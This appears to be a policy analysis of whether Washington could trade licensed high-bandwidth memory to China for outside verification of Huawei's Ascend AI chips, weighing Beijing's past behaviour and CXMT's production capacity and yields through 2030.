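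The two policies also give Beijing different incentives. Rhodium Group points out that under a sliding scale, Beijing's support for Chinese chipmakers has the added benefit of forcing Washington to loosen its controls further. Under the exchange, China would get more memory by opening more chips to outside checks.

Some critics would object to both, because a deal for verification would still mean negotiating over a security control. The Congressional Research Service reports that some former officials see bargaining over security controls for trade concessions or revenue as a break with the past American practice of refusing such negotiations with China.

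### Three forms the offer could take

The three forms below are illustrations, and their numbers are hypothetical unless a source is named.

Under a cap by generation, the United States would license any quantity of older HBM and keep restricting newer kinds. BIS could define the cap by bandwidth density, the measure in its current rule. A limit of 5 would allow HBM2E and exclude HBM3, which has a density of roughly 7. The December 2024 controls offer some precedent for treating generations differently. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, they restrict advanced HBM for all of China, but less advanced versions only for certain users and uses.

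If the cap were set at HBM2E, China could buy as much memory as it could get for chips like the 910C. Eight HBM2E stacks provide up to about 3.7 TB/s, slightly less than the Ascend 950DT has. If the cap also allowed HBM3, eight stacks would provide about 6.6 TB/s. Washington would keep control of the faster HBM3E and HBM4 but give up any limit on the number of chips. The cap would allow the generations that CXMT is likely to master first, so Beijing would have little reason to concede much for access to them.

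A quota per attested chip would tie memory deliveries to the number of chips that outsiders had already checked. Washington might first license 400,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for 50,000 eight-stack chips, and release the next batch only after Huawei had accounted for nearly all of the first. China's supply would grow as it declared more chips, and might include newer generations of memory. Washington would keep a ceiling on the total and a count of the declared chips, and would risk only one batch at a time.

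The quota would need to allow for manufacturing failures. If 70 percent of packaged chips worked, as AI Frontiers assumes, each working eight-stack chip would use up more than 11 stacks on average. Huawei could keep working chips by reporting them as failures, so it would have to hand over all the chips it reported as failed for destruction. Aarne and Petrie recommend a similar rule for discarded devices.

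The strictest form of the trade would keep loose memory stacks out of China. Huawei would send its logic dies to a packaging plant in another country, where workers would attach the memory and inspectors would check the governance feature before the finished chips went to China. China would get chips with high-bandwidth memory, and perhaps better packaging than it has at home. The United States would keep control of every stack until it was inside an inspected chip, so Huawei could not stockpile memory or divert it to undeclared chips.

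Such a plant would also let inspectors test chips at random. Aarne and Petrie suggest thorough testing of about one device in a thousand, including detailed imaging for some of them. If *p* is the share of chips tested and *n* is the number of altered chips, the chance of testing at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At one in a thousand, that is about 10 percent for 100 altered chips, 63 percent for 1,000 and over 99 percent for 5,000. Random tests would probably expose cheating on the scale needed to train a large model, if they could detect the alteration. They would not stop Huawei from tampering with chips after the chips reached China.

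Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that is not yet ready, which makes an overseas plant more attractive until chip features mature. Beijing would probably like this option least, because Huawei would have to hand its dies to foreigners and the host government could seize them in a dispute.

Washington would also have legal work to do. A finished Ascend counts as a processor under the export rules, so an overseas plant would probably need a license for the whole chip, not just its memory. All three forms would also conflict with the Commerce Department's May 2025 guidance. According to Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), the guidance bars anyone, American or not, from using, selling or financing the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and probably comparable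 Chinese chips. The department would have to narrow the guidance before licensing memory for the same family of chips.

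## What Beijing has asked for and what it distrusts

Chinese officials asked for looser HBM controls in the summer of 2025, during tariff negotiations with Washington. They have not said publicly what they would give in return, and there is no public sign that either government has raised governance features on Ascend chips. Any prediction of Beijing's answer to such an offer has to rest on the 2025 request, China's treatment of Nvidia's chips and its rules on its own technology.

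### The August 2025 request

The Financial Times first reported on August 10, 2025, that Chinese officials wanted the Trump administration to relax its restrictions on HBM as part of a trade deal. The officials had told this to experts in Washington ahead of a possible summit between Trump and Xi, according to *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal*, a Reuters summary of the report in Free Malaysia Today. The Financial Times said the controls were making it harder for Huawei and other Chinese companies to develop their own AI chips.

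The sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter. The White House, the State Department and China's foreign ministry did not immediately comment, so neither government has confirmed the request on the record. The claim is still credible because the two governments faced an August 12 deadline for a trade deal, as Semafor noted, and the insider who warned of a gift to Huawei and SMIC evidently took the idea seriously.

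Chinese authorities later obstructed purchases of Nvidia chips that Washington had licensed, which suggests that Beijing wanted HBM more than it wanted Nvidia's processors. Neither Reuters nor Semafor reported that preference.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. News coverage of the three meetings does not appear to mention HBM. This is only weak evidence that China has dropped the subject, since the 2025 request became public only because unnamed people described it to a newspaper.

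The best evidence about the May meeting is the US trade representative's statement afterward that chip export controls had not come up. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported that the leaders discussed shared standards for AI safety but signed nothing. If the trade representative's account is complete, Xi did not ask for HBM in May.

The September meeting produced a little more. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, which reported no major breakthroughs. An incident channel lets officials warn each other when something goes wrong, but it does not let either side inspect the other's chips. The officials who staff it might be the natural people to discuss how such inspections could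 work.

In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under license. In its summary of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI but gave no details, according to China Money Network.

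None of the three summits changed the HBM control. Washington had opened the way for H200 sales four months before the first summit, and tightened its rules on overseas data centers three days before the last. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded by accusing the United States of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

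Beijing's priorities may have changed since 2025. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told China Money Network that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls." If she is right, Chinese negotiators now focus mostly on preventing new restrictions, and asking to loosen an old one would compete with that goal.

China could also offer trade concessions in exchange for HBM. In 2025 it suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that suspension was due to lapse in late November 2026. Chinese officials could offer to extend the suspension or to buy more American farm goods, which Trump has said he wants. They made the 2025 request for HBM in the middle of a trade negotiation and probably expected to give concessions of this kind in return. The request is therefore decent evidence that Beijing wanted HBM,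 but only weak evidence of whether it would let outsiders check Huawei's chips to get it.

### The dispute over the H20

Beijing has been much more open about its distrust of functions that foreigners might control. In mid-July 2025 the Trump administration promised to license Nvidia's H20 chip for China again. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 and submit supporting documents. A backdoor is a hidden way for someone other than the owner to access or control a device.

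The regulator gave two reasons. American lawmakers had called for advanced chips sold abroad to carry tracking and positioning functions, and American AI experts had reportedly said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The notice contained no technical evidence that the H20 had either function. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and in early August it argued in a public statement that kill switches and built-in backdoors would be a gift to hackers.

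Official commentary went further than the notice. On August 1 the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily asked in a headline how Nvidia could be trusted, and it demanded convincing proof that the company's chips were safe. About a week later, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, called the H20 neither advanced nor safe and reminded readers that they could choose not to buy it.

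The Chinese regulator objected to an American proposal for location verification as well as to a product, and treated the proposal as grounds for suspecting chips already on sale. Chinese officials would presumably scrutinize at least as closely a feature that Washington had asked Huawei to add in exchange for high-bandwidth memory.

Unlike in the H20 case, Huawei would design the feature and SMIC would make the chip, so Beijing would not have to trust American hardware. A feature that could only sign statements, and could not accept outside commands, would also avoid the fear of remote shutdown. The fear of tracking would remain, because attestation gives outsiders information about a chip that they could not otherwise get. Statements about a chip's location or the size of its cluster could help a foreign military find China's most important data centers. The more of the design China controlled,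 the harder it would be for Washington to trust the result.

The dispute may also have been partly about bargaining or protecting Huawei. The regulator acted about two weeks after Washington reopened H20 sales, and its suspicions gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips. An official who raised security fears mainly for commercial reasons might set them aside for a component that Huawei wanted. The public record does not show how far officials believed the security concerns they raised.

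### Licensed Nvidia chips that did not move

China's treatment of the H200 lasted longer and affected far more computing power. Washington cleared roughly ten Chinese companies to buy it, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and allowed each up to 75,000 chips, Stan reported. No chips had shipped by the May summit. In July an American trade official said very few had been delivered to mainland China and Hong Kong, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them. In November Bessent described "a paucity of orders," which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips.

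Ten companies buying 75,000 chips each would have received 750,000 H200s. Each H200 does about twice as much arithmetic as an Ascend 950, so together they would have roughly matched 1.5 million 950s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make that many Ascend chips of all types in 2026. The H200s would also have had as much HBM capacity as about 826,000 Ascend 910Cs. These are upper limits, because the companies might not have ordered their full allowance. Even so, Beijing gave up a great deal of computing power it could have had within months.

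Beijing may have had several reasons for this, each with a different consequence for HBM. If it was mainly protecting Huawei's sales, it should welcome foreign memory, which would help Huawei make more chips. If it feared backdoors, it would have less reason to worry about memory than about processors, because a memory stack has no network connection of its own. According to CSIS, Huawei was still getting its HBM from foreign makers, chiefly Samsung, when the controls began in December 2024.

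Beijing may also have disliked the terms. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) made H200 sales depend on "certain security requirements." If Chinese officials refused the chips because of Washington's conditions, they would probably resist the exchange too, since its conditions would be much more intrusive. But China had discouraged purchases of the H20 before those requirements existed, so the terms are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

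Beijing was able to refuse the H200 partly because Chinese companies were renting advanced chips in Southeast Asia, which the November rule is meant to stop. If customs officers begin releasing H200s in the coming months, that would suggest that a shortage of computing power can outweigh Beijing's preference for domestic chips. It would also make it more plausible that China would accept conditions on memory too.

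### The draft rule on memory technology

In early December 2026, reports appeared that China might restrict the licensing of its memory technology abroad. Downing (2026) wrote in *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing* that under a draft rule, companies would need Beijing's approval to export the wafer-bonding technology used in 3D NAND, the flash memory in solid-state drives. This could affect reported patent deals between Samsung, SK Hynix and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading flash maker. The rule would also cover some DRAM technology.

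The rule appears to be a proposal that China's commerce and science ministries published on October 16. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The additions include design technology for 3D flash memory and for 2.5D and 3D AI chips, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The official notice, in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), invited comments until November 15.

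Part of the regime already applies. Since October 16, Chinese companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology to a foreigner or license it for use abroad, even if the deal was already under way. They must name the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value. They will also need approval for restricted technologies, but only once the ministries finish the revision.

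The draft covers technology exports from China, so it would not stop Huawei from importing HBM. The commerce ministry said in a Q&A, reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), that products made with the listed technologies are also exempt. The ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country.

China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports could complicate the exchange, particularly if Huawei sends its logic dies abroad for packaging. Ascend chips use 2.5D packaging, which joins logic to HBM by placing the dies side by side on an interposer. If Huawei had to give foreign inspectors its design files to check a governance feature, Beijing might treat that as an export of restricted technology. A Xinhua article by Xie and Huang (2026), *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, reported that companies having chips manufactured abroad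 would qualify for almost immediate automatic licenses. That might also cover packaging, but the Ministry of Commerce seems unlikely to have had foreign inspection in mind.

The draft also gives Beijing some influence over Samsung and SK Hynix, the companies that would supply the memory. They need American permission to sell HBM to Huawei and may soon need Chinese permission to use YMTC's bonding patents. Beijing could delay the patent licenses to press them to lobby Washington for HBM sales, though there is no evidence that it has tried this.

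### Would China accept conditions?

China might accept conditions in exchange for HBM because Huawei needs it now. The 2025 request supports this view, as does Huawei's apparent use of smuggled memory, since a company with enough Chinese HBM would have little reason to take that risk. Alternatively, Beijing might refuse conditions because domestic supply is on its way. CXMT has begun limited production of HBM3E and sent samples to the chip designers T-Head and Cambricon in October, although only 20 to 30 percent of its output works, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026).

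The H200 episode seems to favor the second reading, but it is a weaker guide to memory than it looks. With the H200, Beijing had to choose between Chinese AI companies that wanted better chips and Chinese chipmakers that wanted customers, and it chose the chipmakers. Huawei, one of those chipmakers, would be a buyer of HBM, and CXMT would be the company asking for protection. In August 2025 CXMT had almost no HBM to sell, so Beijing could back Huawei with little harm to CXMT. That choice will become harder as CXMT's production grows, so Beijing's interest in foreign memory may fade before the shortage ends.

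Beijing's attitude to AI risk also affects whether Chinese officials would see any benefit in verification beyond the memory they would get in return. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said in October that China wants to work with other countries on the danger of losing control of AI, on the basis of equality and mutual benefit. An agreement that put attestation on Huawei's chips but not on Nvidia's would be hard to describe in those terms, and Beijing might reasonably ask for the same feature on American chips. Beijing has also dismissed as fearmongering an AI industry proposal to slow development, which suggests that it would not accept inspections for the sake of safety alone.

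China probably still wants foreign HBM and would offer ordinary trade concessions for it, but it would probably reject a governance feature that Washington designed or could control. It is much less clear how China would respond to a feature designed in China, with limited reporting and with matching obligations for American chips, because nobody is known to have offered one.

A new request for finished HBM stacks, made after CXMT began sending out samples, would show that Beijing still considered domestic supply too slow. A request for the machines that make HBM would suggest that it cared more about independence. Washington could also test Beijing's willingness to negotiate by offering memory for perhaps 10,000 chips in return for a trial of a feature that Huawei designed itself. If Chinese officials argued about what the chips should report, there would be something to negotiate. If they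 refused even the most limited outside check, more memory would be unlikely to change their minds.

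## How tight the memory shortage is and how long it will last

Licensed HBM is worth most to Beijing while Huawei cannot get enough memory elsewhere. Huawei now uses smuggled HBM, new HBM from Chinese factories, slower non-HBM memory, and foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled before the December 2024 controls. Epoch AI added up these sources to reach its estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026.

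| Source of memory | Chip | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 |

The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship, but Epoch AI considers the split uncertain. If the split is roughly right, half the chips have no HBM. More than half of the rest depend on the stockpile or on memory that smugglers brought in during 2025, and Huawei cannot count on either in 2027.

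### The stockpile from 2024

Estimates of China's HBM stockpile range from about 11 million to 13 million stacks. Patel and colleagues attribute 11.4 million to Samsung's direct sales, and reach 13 million by adding other suppliers and routes. Samsung was keen to sell to China because it had failed to get its HBM into the main Western AI chips. Washington had also signaled the restriction for months before announcing it. At eight stacks per chip, 13 million stacks would supply about 1.6 million 910Cs.

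Huawei has already used most of this memory. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. By its count, Huawei then made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. It also assumes that one packaged chip in five fails, so this production used about 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million were enough for about 280,000 working 910Cs in 2026. (The other 150,000 910Cs in the table reflect smuggled memory that let Huawei save some of its stockpile in 2025.)

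The remainder depends heavily on the size of the initial stockpile. If it was only 11.4 million stacks, the same calculation leaves about 1.5 million, enough for roughly 150,000 chips.

Patel and colleagues expected China to run short of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Epoch AI now expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If smuggling and Chinese production then continued at their 2026 rates, Huawei could make only about 320,000 HBM-equipped chips a year, down from 750,000. Chinese production is growing, but 2027 will be the first year Huawei has no large reserve of foreign memory.

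The stockpile also consists mainly of HBM2E, which suits the 910C but not the newer 950DT. The 950DT holds four memory stacks, and even its smaller 96 GB version needs 24 GB in each. The stockpiled stacks hold only 16 GB and are too slow for it. An American offer limited to HBM2E would help Huawei only if the company kept making the 910C or designed another chip around the older memory.

### Smuggled memory

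Nobody has published a reliable count of smuggled HBM. Epoch AI looked at the monthly revenue of two distributors that allegedly supply China, treated anything above their usual level as smuggling revenue, and converted it to memory at an assumed $15 per GB. It then assumed that Huawei received 80 percent of the memory. This gives enough memory for 80,000 chips in 2026, but Epoch AI calls that figure a scenario rather than an estimate to rely on.

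This method could overestimate smuggling if the distributors' revenue rose for legitimate reasons, or underestimate it because other smugglers would not appear in their accounts. If the distributors charged $30 per GB instead of the assumed price, the same revenue would correspond to half as much memory, or about 40,000 chips.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues thought that one large smuggling scheme had stopped after they exposed it, though they did not think all smuggling had ended. Nine months later, Wang and colleagues wrote that some Chinese companies were still obtaining foreign HBM3. Memory from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers raised their prices by 20 to 50 percent in September 2026 as memory became more expensive.

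Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves, according to an investigation by The Information summarized in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). Both Korean companies said that they comply with the export rules. The investigation relied on anonymous sources and included no shipment volumes, so it is weak evidence about the scale of smuggling.

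Huawei's request is still a good sign of how short of memory it is. Huawei buys far more memory than any of its customers and should be better at finding it, so it would have little reason to ask them to find it if it had enough. The request also suggests that Huawei does not expect Chinese factories to meet its memory needs in 2027, when the 960 is due.

### A $360 stack and a $4,000 quote

Epoch AI assumes a price of $15 per GB, at which a 24 GB stack costs $360. According to Stan, a chip broker in Shenzhen told The Information that a single HBM3E unit now sells for about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. HBM3E stacks hold 24 GB with eight dies or 36 GB with twelve, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. The broker's price works out to about $167 per GB for the smaller stack, 11 times Epoch AI's figure, or about $111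 per GB for the larger one, a little over seven times Epoch AI's figure, depending on which the broker meant.

The 96 GB version of the 950DT needs four 24 GB stacks, which would cost $1,440 at the assumed price and $16,000 at the broker's. Epoch AI guesses that the chip sells for about $20,000, so memory at the broker's price would be 80 percent of that. Huawei could hardly make hundreds of thousands of chips with memory at that price unless it raised its own prices sharply or customers paid for the memory separately. This may be one reason it has asked customers to find their own memory.

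The price gap is decent evidence that some Chinese buyers are desperate for HBM, but it does not show how many stacks they buy at $4,000. That figure is one broker's quote, and the price of a smuggled stack has to cover legal risk, several middlemen and stacks that break on the way.

The $360 figure is also a poor estimate of the current legal price of HBM. Epoch AI calls $15 per GB very conservative, and memory of all kinds has become much more expensive. Judging by quarterly figures from Wang and colleagues, CXMT's average DRAM price more than quadrupled between mid-2025 and early 2026. American negotiators also cannot value their offer by multiplying the $3,640 difference by the number of stacks, because large legal sales would lower the broker's price.

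### How far slower memory can replace HBM

The 950PR, which appears not to use HBM, accounts for half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. CXMT could supply its memory because by early 2026 it was already making plenty of LPDDR phone memory. Wang and colleagues calculate that a CXMT wafer yields more than three times as many bits of ordinary DRAM, such as LPDDR, as of HBM.

But the 950PR suits only prefill, so operators still need chips with HBM for decode. Huawei's published specifications through 2029 show no plan to use slower memory in later Ascends, though Epoch AI thinks a severe enough shortage could change its plans. Better algorithms might also reduce the need for bandwidth.

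Chinese companies are working on other substitutes. CXMT is turning to custom DRAM that designers can stack in three dimensions with logic, according to *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026). Chinese firms have made sample chips, but it is unclear whether they can match HBM when running AI models, what they would cost or how many would work in volume production. *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) reviewed several more distant alternatives, including stacked flash memory and magnetic memory, and found none close to adoption. For the next two or three years, slower memory will probably reduce Huawei's need for HBM without removing it.

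### Why stacking is hard

CXMT makes ordinary DRAM in huge quantities but has trouble with HBM, partly because the dies are harder to make. An HBM3 die is three or four times as large as an ordinary DRAM die, according to Tom's Hardware, so it is more likely to contain a defect. It must also meet stricter performance requirements. CXMT has reportedly struggled with a newer transistor design that its competitors adopted at about the same stage of development, and Zakaria thinks the company needs practice with the process more than equipment.

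Stacking then causes more losses, because one bad die or joint can ruin a stack of otherwise good dies. Thinned dies crack or warp easily, the vertical connections must line up through the whole stack, and the finished stack has to shed heat from its middle layers.

Wang and colleagues model these losses for CXMT's eight-die HBM3. They assume that about 35 percent of the DRAM dies work and that 70 percent of the stacks built from good dies survive, for an overall yield of about 25 percent. If each die has the same independent chance of surviving stacking, a 70 percent yield for eight-die stacks implies a survival rate of about 95.6 percent per die. At that rate, about 59 percent of twelve-die stacks would survive, and overall yield would fall to about 20 percent. In practice, taller stacks are even harder to make because their dies are usually thinner.

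This may already have affected Huawei's products. Epoch AI infers that the 96 GB version of the 950DT uses four eight-die stacks and the 144 GB version four twelve-die stacks. It assumes that Huawei is shipping the smaller version in 2026 because eight-die stacks are closer to what CXMT can make.

CXMT's method of joining the dies could slow it down at first. Zakaria reports that CXMT is adopting a technique SK Hynix uses, which heats the whole stack at once and then fills the gaps with a molding compound. This is faster than bonding dies one by one and removes heat better, but it controls warping less well. SK Hynix spent several years developing its compound with Namics, a Japanese supplier that sells it to no one else. CXMT will have to develop its own with another supplier, and Zakaria expects that to take years if CXMT wants high yields.

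### CXMT against SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron

CXMT is much closer to the leaders in ordinary DRAM than in HBM. The wafer figures below are Wang and colleagues' forecasts for the end of 2026, and the revenue shares are Counterpoint Research's for the second quarter, as Popa reported them.

| Company | DRAM wafers per month | Share of HBM revenue | Newest HBM in production | Approximate HBM3E yield |
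|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 720,000 | 33% | HBM4 | 70% |
| SK Hynix | 595,000 | 50% | HBM4 | 70% |
| Micron | 385,000 | 18% | HBM4 | 70% |
| CXMT | 350,000 | Almost none | HBM3E, just starting | 20–40% |

Samsung began mass production of HBM4 in February 2026. 许 reports in *三星HBM4E良率突破70%，第七代AI内存开发进入稳定阶段* that more than 70 percent of Samsung's next product, HBM4E, was passing reliability tests by the end of June, and that the industry considers a process mature at 80 percent. SK Hynix has sent HBM4E samples to customers.

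Estimates of CXMT's lag depend on what people measure. SK Hynix started mass production of HBM3E in 2024, which puts CXMT about two years behind. But people familiar with CXMT told The Information that it was three to five years behind, as the Korean business site The Investor reported in September 2026. The longer estimate seems more realistic, because a source told Reuters that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests.

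CXMT also has a commercial reason to go slowly on HBM. Its operating margin reached about 70 percent in early 2026 from selling almost only ordinary DRAM, and every wafer it moves to HBM earns less. Wang and colleagues found that the prospectus for its July stock market listing does not mention HBM, and that most of the planned spending was for ordinary production lines and DRAM upgrades. They expect Beijing to push the company toward HBM anyway. The government has some influence over the company because state-backed investors hold over 30 percent of its shares.

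XMC, based in Wuhan, is much smaller. According to Tom's Hardware, it planned a line for about 3,000 HBM wafers a month and bonds dies with techniques from its parent company, YMTC. Epoch AI assumes that XMC will make a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sell all of it to Huawei. The second assumption may be too generous, since XMC and Huawei both denied in 2024 that they were working together on HBM, the South China Morning Post reported. Even if it is wrong, XMC makes too little HBM to change the overall shortage.

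### The claim of mass production at 40 percent yield

In early December 2026, several outlets reported that CXMT had started mass production of HBM3E in November, with a yield of about 40 percent. The earliest report found is a Chinese technology story from December 5, 快科技's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026), which cites a Morgan Stanley research note. Two more stories followed on December 7. The Korean one, 장 (2026), *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*, cites 快科技. The Taiwanese one, 林 (2026), *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期*, quotes the note, which attributes the figure to the investment bank's own checks. The three stories count as one piece of evidence because they all rely on Morgan Stanley.

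The claim seems to conflict with *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026), published ten days before the first of these stories. It also conflicts with an estimate that the Japanese bank Nomura had published two days earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Report |
|---|---|---|
| June 23 | Wang and colleagues | Modeled yield of about 25% for HBM3 |
| September 1 | Tom's Hardware, relaying The Information | Trial production of HBM3E has begun |
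| October 28 | Popa, relaying Reuters | HBM3E yield of 20–30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix; limited production within two months |
| November 25 | Downing | No Chinese maker has HBM in volume yet |
| December 3 | Nomura, relayed by 장 | HBM yield of about 25% after final testing |
| December 5 | Morgan Stanley, relayed by 快科技 | Mass production of HBM3E since November at about 40% yield |

The reports about production are fairly easy to reconcile. A line that started in November would have shipped very little by November 25, and a November start fits the schedule Reuters reported in October. "Mass production" may just mean that CXMT has begun selling its output in whatever quantity.

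The two banks' yield figures are harder to reconcile, but they may measure different things. Nomura counted stacks that passed final testing. If Morgan Stanley's 40 percent refers to DRAM dies before stacking, the 70 percent stacking yield in Wang and colleagues' model would reduce it to 28 percent, close to Nomura's figure. If it refers to finished stacks, CXMT's yield has risen very quickly since October. That is possible, since Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly started HBM3E production at yields of 10 to 20 percent and now reach about 70 percent.

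CXMT has missed earlier forecasts. In October 2025, Fudzilla's *China ships HBM3 as local chipmakers catch up* relayed a prediction that CXMT would begin full production of HBM3 that year. It didn't, and Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported in 2026 that CXMT had not yet placed orders for mass production of HBM3, which it had planned for the first half of the year. A change of plan may be part of the reason, since Wang and colleagues thought CXMT might skip HBM3 for HBM3E. Still, until someone takes apart an Ascend chip and finds CXMT's HBM3E, the safest assumptions seem to be a yield of 25 to 40 percent and a very small volume.

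### Wafers for HBM through 2030

Wang and colleagues give the most detailed forecast of CXMT's HBM capacity. The 2030 figure is a rougher projection by Epoch AI, which expects that capacity to grow about tenfold from the end of 2026.

| End of year | CXMT wafers per month for HBM | Share of CXMT's DRAM wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% |
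| 2030 | About 300,000 | Over 30% |

The projection for 2030 looks high. It is based on CXMT tripling its total DRAM capacity, but Nomura forecasts about 600,000 wafers a month in 2030, less than double the current level. If 30 percent of those went to HBM, CXMT would have about 180,000 HBM wafers a month. Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case in which all Chinese memory makers together produce 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 600,000 of them for HBM. That 2 million total is well above an outside estimate of 1.4 million.

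Finished chips arrive later than these figures suggest. The table shows capacity at the end of each year, and Epoch AI allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing the AI chip that uses it. Chips finished in 2027 will therefore contain memory from wafers that CXMT started between about August 2026 and July 2027. If capacity grows evenly during each year, CXMT will start an average of about 33,000 HBM wafers a month over that period, not the 55,000 in the table. For chips finished in 2028, the average is about 62,000. Allowing for these two delays cut Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three quarters.

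Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028, as Alibaba, Cambricon, Baidu and others make more chips of their own.

Beijing could speed this up by ordering CXMT to convert more lines to HBM. Patel and colleagues calculated that China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks with less than half of its DRAM wafers. But CXMT would first need the equipment to convert the lines, and China would have less memory for its phones, computers and servers during a worldwide shortage.

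### Imported tools

American controls cover only some of the machines that CXMT and its packaging partners need to make more HBM. Epoch AI lists the machines that fill the vertical holes with metal as controlled. The controls cover machines for etching the holes from the American company Lam Research, but not from Japan's Tokyo Electron. Most tools for cutting, bonding and inspection are uncontrolled, and thinning machines face only limited restrictions.

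Sources disagree about whether export controls cover the machines used to bond HBM. Patel and colleagues wrote that advanced ones, such as those from South Korea's Hanmi, were restricted, while Zakaria wrote two months later that no controls applied to HBM bonding equipment. The disagreement matters little. Patel and colleagues thought older machines could do the job more slowly without adding much cost, and CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024.

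The hole-etching machines matter more, and Japan is the main foreign source still open to CXMT. The Chinese toolmakers AMEC and Naura also sell such machines. Zakaria believes these machines are probably good enough, though he warns that the companies may exaggerate their performance. Chinese toolmakers meet only about 15 percent of the country's needs for advanced etching tools of all kinds and 5 to 10 percent for deposition tools, which lay down thin layers of material. A Japanese ban on sales of these tools would probably slow CXMT's expansion but might not stop it.

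China's main obstacle beyond HBM4 is lithography, the printing of patterns onto silicon. CXMT can probably make the DRAM for HBM4 with the older lithography machines it already has, as Micron did. Zakaria expects HBM4E to be much harder to make without extreme ultraviolet machines, which China cannot import. HBM4E also works best with an advanced logic die at the bottom of the stack, and SMIC would struggle to make enough of those. HBM4E would therefore keep its bargaining value longest.

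### When the offer loses most of its value

An offer of HBM3E or older memory will probably lose most of its value around the end of 2028. By then Chinese factories should be able to supply roughly half of the HBM that Chinese chip designers want, and Beijing will expect them to supply the rest soon.

This estimate starts from Morgan Stanley's forecast, reported by 林, that China will have enough domestic HBM3E for about 800,000 AI chips in 2027. That would leave more than 80 percent of the AI chips China ships that year without it, which implies total shipments above 4 million. CXMT's average wafer starts for HBM should nearly double for chips finished in 2028. If its yield also rises from 50 percent to 65 percent, there would be enough HBM for about 2 million AI chips that year. With further growth in wafer starts, the figure could pass 3 million in 2029.

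Chinese companies' demand will grow beyond 4 million chips, and each new Ascend is likely to carry more memory, so the shortage could last longer than estimated. But chips like the 950PR need no HBM, so not all of those chips add to the demand for HBM. The estimate could easily be wrong by a year either way.

The offer is also worth less in its first years than China's shortage suggests, because an export license does not guarantee that anyone has memory to sell. Morgan Stanley puts the worldwide DRAM shortfall at about 17 percent in 2026 and 15 percent in 2027, and Wang and colleagues think the shortage could last through 2028. Huawei would have to outbid American buyers, many of whom have long-term contracts. If foreign supply stays tight until CXMT has caught up, licensed memory may never be plentiful while China still badly needs it.

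The date would move up to early 2028 or sooner if the government ordered more DRAM lines converted, if ordinary DRAM prices fell and made HBM more attractive to CXMT, or if a substitute for HBM succeeded. A Japanese ban on hole-etching tools or another delay at CXMT could push it back to 2030. CXMT's 17.1 billion yuan plant in Shanghai for stacking and packaging HBM has already slipped from mid-2026 to the end of the year.

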